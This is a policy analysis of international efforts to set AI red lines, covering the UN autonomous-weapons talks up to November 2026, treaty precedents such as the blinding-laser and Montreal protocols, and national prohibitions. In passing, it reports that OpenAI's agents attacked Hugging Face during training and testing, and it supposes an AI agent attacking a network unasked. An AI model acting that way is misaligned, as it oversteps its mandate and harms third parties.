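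Allies tend to object together, so objections are not independent, and consensus is more likely than the calculation suggests. If all 128 parties always took the same position, the text would pass 99% of the time. But if 127 parties would never object and one always would, the text would never pass, even though the average chance of an objection is still below 1%. The autonomous weapons talks have been closer to this second case, so the average level of support is a poor guide to what a consensus body will do. The outcome depends more on who the most determined opponent is and what it wants in exchange for giving way.

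Nuclear diplomacy in 2026 shows how consensus and majority voting can produce different outcomes. A review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that in October an Assembly committee adopted a Japanese resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. The Assembly has approved such a resolution for 33 years in a row, but there is little evidence that any government has dismantled a warhead because of it.

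The Assembly has already endorsed something close to an AI red line. In December 2025 it voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists six of the nine nuclear-armed states among the opponents: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. A year earlier, under a different president, the United States had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It may have objected to the resolution's broader wording, or to the Assembly making the demand at all.

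### Autonomous weapons reach the CCW

In 2013 Christof Heyns, an independent investigator for the UN Human Rights Council, warned that weapons might soon choose their own human targets. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that Heyns's report led to the talks that began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention seemed a natural place for them because it already had protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

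The parties set up a group of governmental experts at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016. Three years later they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which added no new prohibitions. They agreed, among other things, that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

The Sixth Review Conference in 2021 was the first serious attempt to start negotiating a treaty. Sixty-eight states had called for a legal instrument, but Russia, India and the United States were among those that opposed it, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, said it was time for determined states to lead a process outside the convention.

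Most governments stayed, and in November 2023 the parties told the expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters of a treaty treat the elements as a first draft and opponents treat them as a summary of the discussion. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026.

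Support for moving to negotiations grew quickly towards the end. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 46 states that had accepted the text as a basis for negotiations by the end of 2025, and 76 by 4 September 2026. Of those 76, 70 were parties to the convention, or 55% of its membership. The organisation is part of the campaign for a treaty, but it names the states and links to their statements. However, the states had endorsed earlier versions of the text, which changed considerably in the group's last week.

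### What the experts agreed and what they cut

The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) mostly restated existing law. For example, it prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which is already illegal with any weapon. One provision was more demanding. Under it, states would refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from the few they needed for training and countermeasures.

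In the final session, American and Russian diplomats insisted on cuts and worked behind closed doors for about 15 hours, each side with around ten lawyers. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that the diplomats removed a requirement for a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike, along with requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final report omits references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons.

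The experts did agree on a working characterisation of the weapons under discussion, which they had failed to do in 2025. It covers any system that "is capable of" selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. According to an automatic UN transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last day that a weapon's intended purpose does not matter. This avoids the loophole in the blinding laser protocol, which covers only lasers designed to blind. The final text also affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control.

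Turkey accepted the text but stated for the record that it created no new obligations, that words such as "must" referred only to duties a state already had, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Consensus can therefore hide almost as much disagreement as a vote would show. Because the group's mandate was about to run out, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", and the experts adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, officially still the 4th.

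Supporters of a treaty had to decide whether a weaker text that included Russia and the United States was worth more than a stronger one without them. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to negotiate from what remained. Russia welcomed the report and opposed discussing the weapons in any other forum, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This is to be expected, since Russia can veto texts in this forum but not in most others.

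### The Assembly votes

Meanwhile, the General Assembly had been voting on autonomous weapons every year. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed the first resolution in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United Nations press release lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting against. The October 2026 committee vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions.

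The resolutions became more ambitious while the vote totals barely changed, which suggests that the earlier votes reflected more than politeness. In 2023 the committee asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later the Assembly created a separate forum for consultations under UN auspices. The 2025 text called on the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). By October 2026 the committee was calling for negotiations.

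Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the Assembly's resolution of December 2024. In October 2026 the United States and Israel joined them, making five opponents, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine states that abstained. The majority had barely grown in three years, and it no longer included the United States, which has the most advanced military AI.

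### The Review Conference of November 2026

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the Seventh Review Conference open negotiations on a binding instrument, to finish within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding provisions.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November and stalled before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. It accused the EU of politicising the talks, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its conduct in Ukraine. Without an agenda, delegates spent much of the week in closed informal meetings and never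 carried out the planned formal review of the convention.

By midweek, 98 states had backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. One draft would have opened negotiations on a "framework protocol" that mainly codified existing humanitarian law and could add rules where appropriate. A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. The delegates were still meeting on Friday evening.

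Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the expert group's mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus during 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

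HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, suggested other countries were behind Russia's objection. "Nobody's innocent," he said. A consensus rule makes this hard to check, because governments that share an objection can stay quiet while another blocks the text.

Press accounts of several states' positions also conflict. Antena 3, relaying The Guardian, says European and NATO states are open to a new protocol, but then says Britain, France, Germany and Turkey oppose binding law. The states' own votes and statements are a better guide where they exist.

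| State | Votes and statements | Press and campaign accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Voted against in October; in September saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions | Led the opposition |
| United States | Voted against in October | Wanted a non-binding text, but worked for a compromise |
| China | Abstained in October; in September supported developing rules within the convention | Open to a new protocol |
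| Turkey | Said in September that the work should not lead to a binding instrument | Wanted a non-binding text |
| United Kingdom | In September wanted a new mandate with broad support, without saying whether rules should bind | Wanted a non-binding text |
| India | Voted against in 2023, but was not among the five opponents in October 2026 | A key opponent of negotiations |

If the press accounts are broadly right, majority voting would have opened negotiations in Geneva but not produced a treaty that the main military powers were ready to join. Russia's veto determined the wording of the mandate, but the United States and several other countries developing these weapons would still have been reluctant under majority voting.

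### Bans made without the major powers

Campaigners who want to leave the CCW can cite two treaties that followed failed talks there. In May 1996 the convention's parties could agree only to tighten restrictions on landmine use. That October Canada challenged willing states to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and refused the United States an exception for Korea. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions after talks in the CCW stalled in 2006, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in 2008.

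The parties to the CCW have not banned a whole class of weapon since blinding lasers in 1995. They did agree a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, so Antena 3's report that the CCW has adopted no new weapons law in 30 years is slightly unfair.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, by contrast, was adopted by vote at a conference that the General Assembly had voted to convene. It entered into force in 2021, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026). The United States, Russia and China have joined none of the three treaties.

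The landmine ban is the treaty most likely to have changed how states outside it behave. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Open trade in them has nearly stopped. The United States has hardly laid any since the 1991 Gulf War, but it stopped exporting them before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot explain all of the change. However, Russia has laid enormous numbers of them in Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply some to Ukraine.

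Russia's invasion also weakened the ban among its members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they were leaving. Russia had never joined. Finland, which later launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models with Norway, had decided that it could not do without a weapon Russia was using.

The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, after orders fell and some investors turned against the weapon. In 2023, the United States sent Ukraine large numbers of them from its stocks. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has persuaded some banks and pension funds to stop investing in companies that make them, but it has had no visible effect on any country's arsenal.

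The bans had the most influence on states that didn't join when the weapon was of little importance to them. For the United States in the 2000s, landmines were a minor weapon with a bad reputation. Frontier AI is much closer to nuclear weapons, since both leading states regard it as central to their power. A ban made without them could still influence companies and investors, particularly those that sell in the countries that joined, but it probably would not stop either government.

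### Taking a blocked text to the Assembly

When a few states block a treaty in a forum that requires consensus, its supporters can sometimes take the text to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt it by vote. In August 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus. Australia took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that also required consensus. The Assembly adopted that text five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

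The test-ban treaty shows the limits of this tactic. It cannot take effect until 44 named states, including India, have ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The arms trade treaty required only 50 ratifications, from any states, and took effect in 2014, but Russia never signed it and the United States never ratified it.

A similar move is possible for autonomous weapons in 2028. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots has already suggested the General Assembly as an alternative if the CCW cannot agree. Supporters would have the votes, and by then they may have a nearly complete text. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions and nuclear bans, thinks governments could negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Governments would still have to decide whether to restore what the United States and Russia removed in September 2026, but they would have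 little reason to keep those cuts if the two countries were going to stay out anyway.

### How a wider ban sank a narrow one

A UN treaty on human cloning failed even though it could have been adopted by majority vote and nearly every government supported its central prohibition. In 2001 France and Germany proposed that the UN ban reproductive cloning, or creating a baby that is a genetic copy of another person.

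The United States, Costa Rica and many other states wanted the treaty to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research as well. They argued that a narrow treaty would implicitly approve the creation of embryos for destruction and would be hard to enforce, because once laboratories had cloned embryos, somebody could implant one. Britain, Belgium and others regarded the research as legitimate and refused to give it up.

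Each side preferred no treaty to the other side's treaty. In November 2003 the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone debate on a cloning treaty. In March 2005 the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". A government that considered embryo research compatible with human dignity could read that as permission. The declaration passed by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it. Britain said it would not affect British research. There is still no global treaty against cloning a baby.

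Negotiations over AI red lines could split in a similar way. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everybody may oppose a treaty that bans only self-replication, because it could make continued training of larger models look acceptable. Governments with AI industries might then reject the wider ban, leaving neither in place. The advocates of a total cloning ban had a reasonable concern, since a narrow rule can weaken the case for a wider one. But states could have agreed to ban reproductive cloning, and the advocates ended up with neither that ban nor one on research cloning. Negotiators could reduce this risk by putting each prohibition in a separate instrument and stating that leaving an activity out does not mean approving it.

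### Which forum suits which red line

The best forum for a limit depends on how much the limit achieves when some states don't join. A ban on social scoring, like the landmine ban, protects people in each country that adopts it, so willing states could negotiate a treaty without waiting for the rest. The same is true of a ban on AI systems that pose as humans, although a company based in a country outside the treaty could still reach people online.

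A limit on self-replicating systems or superintelligence needs the consent of the states that could build them, chiefly the United States and China. Talks between those two, or among the few states with advanced developers, would have fewer possible objectors than the CCW, but these states would also have the strongest reasons to object. They could later bring an agreed text to the Assembly for wider approval, though countries invited only at that stage would have little chance to change it.

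The Security Council is most promising for dangers that all five permanent members fear from others. In 2004 it unanimously ordered every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups. Through this decision, Resolution 1540, fifteen governments legislated for 176 others, some of which resented it. The Council could similarly require states to stop private groups from using AI to develop a pathogen. It is unlikely to restrict the permanent members' own armed forces. The ICRC's president called for human control over warfare at a Council debate on 24 November 2026 (ICRC, 2026), but a month earlier two permanent members had voted against even a non-binding recommendation on autonomous weapons.

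### What the Global Dialogue can adopt

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state, but it cannot make red lines binding. The General Assembly gave it no power to adopt a treaty, pass a resolution or open negotiations, and confined it to non-military AI. Because states do not have to approve the co-chairs' summary, no government can veto it, but no government has committed itself to its contents either. The next session is in New York in May 2027, dpa-AFX reports.

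Governments can still use the Dialogue to try out wording, find out who else supports a particular limit and announce a declaration of their own during the meeting. The 2027 consultations on "common understandings" may produce something more definite, though the Global Digital Compact they feed into is not binding.

Because the Assembly created the Dialogue by resolution, it could expand the Dialogue's mandate or convene a separate negotiating conference by majority vote. Supporters would need to pay attention to the rules of procedure. In 2024 an Assembly committee voted 168 to 2 to set up a working group on preventing an arms race in space, but required the group to work by consensus, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. That rule lets either of the two opponents, Nicaragua and Russia, block the group's recommendations.

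## How a political commitment becomes binding law

Even if a forum approves an AI red line, most states have no legal duty to observe it until they write it into a treaty, join that treaty and change their own laws. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the only binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. More than two years later, the treaty is still not in force.

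### From mandate to national law

Negotiators need a mandate, a decision about what they may write. The group on autonomous weapons may only "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, so it could finish in 2028 with no text that states can ratify.

After governments sign a treaty, they decide at home whether to ratify it. In the United States, a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to do so. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, three years after Bill Clinton signed it. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but a successor can usually drop it easily.

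A treaty that needs few ratifications may enter into force quickly but bind only states that had nothing to give up. If particular states must ratify it, as with the test-ban treaty, any one of them can hold up the rest. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. An AI treaty could use a similar rule based on computing power. But the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power for AI, according to the UN Panel's figures, so a two-thirds threshold would let it keep the treaty from entering into force.

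States can avoid some of the delay by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on world trade before 1995, operated on this basis for nearly half a century.

A treaty binds states, but an AI red line also has to restrain companies. Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions directly, while in Britain Parliament has to pass a law first. A ban on self-replicating systems would need national legislation almost everywhere, because somebody needs the authority to test models and punish violations.

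States may still be able to declare how they interpret a treaty that forbids reservations. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* lists 17 parties that attached statements to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Most statements broadened the protocol, for example by promising to observe it in peacetime. The United States instead declared that commanders should be judged only on information reasonably available to them at the time. A state with a large AI industry might make a similar declaration about developers whose tests had missed a dangerous capability.

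Amendments normally bind only the states that accept them, so parties to the same treaty can end up with different duties. This is a serious problem for a treaty whose limits need frequent changes.

### A narrow ban adopted early

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use laser weapons against people. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) reports that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where Louise Doswald-Beck was a senior lawyer, held four expert meetings on the subject between 1989 and 1991. Some states had argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so one meeting compared blindness with other battlefield injuries. Sweden then pressed for a 1995 conference on landmines to also have the power to adopt new protocols.

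By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol on lasers. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but under the expected consensus rule its objection would have been enough to block it.

Blinding laser weapons then came close to the market. A Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, the Pentagon renounced lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and supported negotiations.

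The protocol adopted that October follows the Pentagon's wording closely. France understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted almost any weapon with a second purpose, so the negotiators added that blinding need only be one of the weapon's combat functions. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. Austria secured a ban on transferring the weapons. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers using ordinary range-finders might face war crimes charges, so the duty to avoid blinding people with other lasers falls on states rather than on individual soldiers.

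The delegates also had to define blindness. A specialist told them that visual acuity, the usual measure, was irrelevant to laser injuries, which destroy parts of the retina. Some delegations still insisted on a number so that they could establish whether anyone had violated the protocol. The final text describes blindness as serious, irreversible loss of sight and also specifies an acuity of less than 20/200. AI negotiators may adopt limits on training computation for the same reason, even if experts tell them that computation is a poor measure of danger.

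The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser that same month. The protocol could not enter into force until 20 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 20th in January 1998 (Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Protocol* (1998)), and the protocol entered into force that July. China joined in 1998 and Russia in 1999, but the United States did not join until 2009. The protocol now has 110 parties, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

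The protocol probably succeeded because the major powers had to give up only a marginal weapon and could keep the lasers they used every day. Michael Matheson, a former American negotiator, said at a webinar organised by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, that this narrow scope had helped persuade reluctant states.

Unlike a cap on frontier training, a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons has a similar advantage, since governments could accept it and still use AI for almost everything else. The timing of the blinding laser ban may also be hard to repeat. Governments took the weapons seriously only when they were nearly ready, but acted before armies depended on them. That period may already be over for AI systems that can break into computer networks.

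### A framework followed by stricter rules

The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) required states to cooperate on research but set no limits on the chemicals suspected of destroying ozone. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol under the convention. It required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

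The parties could move so quickly because the Montreal Protocol allows "adjustments". Expert panels review the science at least every four years. The parties can then tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. Since 1990 the vote has also required majorities among both developing and industrialised countries. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, about six months after formal notification, without ratification. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it.

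The Montreal Protocol also made it costly to stay out. Parties had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties, and later stopped exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid these restrictions by showing that it complied with the limits. Developing countries with low consumption got an extra ten years to meet the limits, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for their transition. The ozone treaties now have 198 parties, including every UN member.

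Negotiators of an AI treaty could copy the adjustment procedure fairly directly, for example by letting the parties change a limit on training computation after each scientific review. The trade restrictions would be harder to copy, because customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs, but a company can send a model's weights across a border over the internet. Chips and access to data centres are easier to restrict than weights.

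The ozone treaties also had an economic advantage that AI limits may lack. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest could expect to sell the substitutes. But if a government wants a more capable AI system for the added capability itself, a less capable one is not a substitute.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, so governments had time to begin with research. Because AI develops much faster, Finke argues that an agreement should impose restrictions from the start and settle the conditions for relaxing them later.

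### A broad treaty with wide exceptions

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

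According to LexBlog, the convention enters into force about three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories had ratified in November, the convention could not have entered into force before 2027.

Governments get some of the benefit of a treaty just by signing it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) describes an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Ratification may require a vote in parliament and new legislation. It would also create a conference of the parties, which could interpret the convention and gradually develop common expectations, so a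 government that likes the present vagueness has a reason to delay ratifying.

Ratifying the convention would create few red lines. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. The convention excludes national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect national security or, in most cases, to research on systems not yet available for use. Much of frontier model development could fall under the research exception. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions to limit the convention's effectiveness.

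The provision closest to a red line requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could meet this requirement without banning anything. Schwab and colleagues note that the text does not address loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction, and creates no duties specific to general-purpose models.

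| | Blinding laser protocol | Montreal Protocol | Council of Europe AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Do not use or transfer one kind of weapon | Phase out listed chemicals on a schedule | Keep AI consistent with broad principles |
| Needed to enter into force | 20 states | 11 parties with two-thirds of consumption | 5 parties, including 3 member states |
| Time from adoption to force | 33 months | 15 months | Not in force after more than two years |
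| How its rules change | New negotiations | Adjustments that bind all parties | Amendments that every party must accept |
| Parties | 110 | 198 | The EU has ratified |

The convention could still become more useful if its parties added stricter protocols, as the ozone parties did. But the ozone negotiators had a small group of chemicals to regulate and new evidence of damage. The AI convention covers almost every use of the technology, and its parties have not agreed which dangers to address first.

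### What national and regional laws already forbid

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most developed set of AI prohibitions in binding law. Article 5 bans social scoring and manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It also bans indiscriminately collecting facial images to build recognition databases, and using biometric data to infer people's political opinions. Police may use live facial recognition in public only in certain cases, such as searching for a missing person. Companies that use a prohibited practice face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

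None of these prohibitions concerns self-replication, cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. To address those dangers, the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it generally identifies as those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how to do this. Schwab and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn. The office could therefore keep a dangerous model off the European market even though no provision bans the dangerous capability by name.

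Other jurisdictions have done less. Schwab and colleagues found 127 AI prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions. Ninety restrict uses, 24 capabilities and 13 outcomes. About half of the prohibitions on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. None takes effect at a defined capability threshold. Just over half of all the prohibitions fall within the domains the Athens Roundtable discussed, but these are concentrated in manipulation, children's safety and human rights.

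| Red line | AI-specific law in the twenty jurisdictions | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | EU bans, with exceptions for police | National security |
| Manipulation | EU ban where it causes significant harm | Harm that is hard to trace to one system |
| Child sexual abuse material | Criminal and online safety laws in several countries | Many apply only after someone makes or shares the material |
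| Posing as a human | EU duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | No general ban |
| Loss of control | EU duties to reduce risk; elsewhere mostly guidance | No agreed definition or threshold |
| Weapons of mass destruction | One prohibition | Almost no AI-specific bans |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | No prohibitions | No AI-specific bans |
| Autonomous weapons and nuclear command | Outside the AI Act and the study | Military uses |

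Breaking into a computer network or building a biological weapon is already a crime in most countries, whatever tools the criminal uses. But ordinary criminal law usually applies to a person who intends harm, so it is poorly suited to cases where an AI agent attacks a network without being asked to, or a developer releases a model capable of helping a terrorist.

The study also leaves out the United States and China. California, home to several leading developers, passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law gives the public more information but does not ban any particular capability.

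Negotiators would struggle to combine national laws even where those laws address the same danger. On loss of control, for example, guidelines in the United Arab Emirates reject AI that deceives or hurts people autonomously. An assessment framework in New South Wales includes questions about limits on self-replication and the ability to shut a system down. India wants human approval for critical actions, while the EU's code of practice concerns whether a developer should proceed. A developer could satisfy any one of these rules and fail another.

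The most strictly worded prohibitions have the weakest enforcement. Of 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 do not mention any way to detect a violation. Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or similar body, but none has made that body responsible for monitoring a prohibition. A government could fix this without waiting for a treaty by giving its institute that responsibility and requiring a regulator to act on its findings.

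### Market access as a substitute for a treaty

Emmanuel Macron has proposed making market access depend on the principles of the Paris Call, according to dpa-AFX. This would apply the logic of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions to companies. Experts disagree about how far such conditions would spread if the European Union adopted them. Schwab and colleagues review the argument that they might not spread far because AI developers can easily comply in one market without changing what they do in others. When the EU tightened its data protection law, many firms rebuilt their systems and then used them everywhere, but an AI developer can sell the same model worldwide and supply the extra safety documents only in Europe. The opposing argument is that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures within the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

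Both arguments are plausible, and they suggest that a condition's effect outside Europe depends heavily on its wording. Requiring a developer to publish a risk report would change little elsewhere, but requiring that a model fail an agreed replication test would probably affect the version sold everywhere, unless the developer left the European market or added safeguards only for European users.

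Conditions on sales also leave a large gap if they apply only to finished products. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during training and testing, so such conditions would not have covered the attack. To cover incidents like this, a regulator would have to make a company's right to sell depend on how it conducts all of its research, including research in other countries. The US government would probably see that as foreign regulation of American laboratories, and might retaliate.

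Countries with smaller markets could gain influence by adopting identical conditions. They could also start with government purchasing, where a state can require evidence of safety as a customer without passing a general law. Japan already requires some testing of generative AI systems that its government buys.

### How an agreement should end

Governments are unlikely to accept a limit on frontier AI if they cannot see how it might be lifted. Finke surveyed earlier treaties, including those on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the ozone layer, and found that none specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. Most of their exit provisions deal with a state that wants to leave early.

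Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the computation used in training, and distinguishes a "relaxation condition", which raises the cap, from a "termination condition", which ends the agreement. Finke says a good condition should, in order of importance, accurately reflect whether the danger has fallen, leave states some freedom to decide for themselves, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties.

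The obvious conditions for lifting the limits all have problems. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether lifting them is safe, and developers could spend the final year preparing to race. If the parties instead waited for a period without serious AI incidents, somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident deliberately, and a good record with restricted models would be weak evidence about more powerful ones. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments may not want to let it decide for them.

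Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to address AI systems acting outside human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

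This gives researchers time, but a party that wants the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that the agreement of a smaller group of signatories might be enough. Alternatively, the limits could continue unless a party acts to end them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, worked that way. It would have continued beyond 1936 if Japan had not given two years' notice in 1934.

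A party could also leave Finke's agreement early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke bases this period on the fastest recent construction of a frontier data centre, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the parties would have time to respond. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

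Withdrawal clauses have a mixed record. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and it has twice given notice that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Many governments still do not accept the withdrawal as valid. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if every state able to develop frontier AI had joined.

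Barring states from withdrawing from a treaty would be risky, because a government that fears being trapped may refuse to join, or may join and cheat. If a treaty says nothing about withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally rules it out, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A long notice period, combined with inspections that continue until the withdrawal takes effect, might protect the other parties better than a formal ban on leaving.

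### Binding law when the technology changes within months

A treaty that named today's AI tests or capability scores might be useless by the time it took effect. The blinding laser protocol took 33 months to enter into force. At the doubling rate cited by the UN Panel, the length of certain software tasks that AI systems can complete would grow by a factor of 26 to about 300 in that time.

Political commitments can be much faster than treaties. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises for the Soviet Union eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without negotiating a treaty. But they had not agreed to any inspections, and the United States later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

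The AI declarations offer little support for another argument for flexible commitments, that governments will promise more when the promise does not bind them. Most of the declarations are vague even though none is binding, so governments seem to avoid precise limits even when breaking them would have no legal consequences.

The case for binding law is stronger when a promise needs to survive a change of government or a competitor's breakthrough. A state can still leave a treaty, but it usually has to give notice, which warns the other parties. If the state has also passed a national law, courts and regulators can enforce that law against companies even if ministers lose interest.

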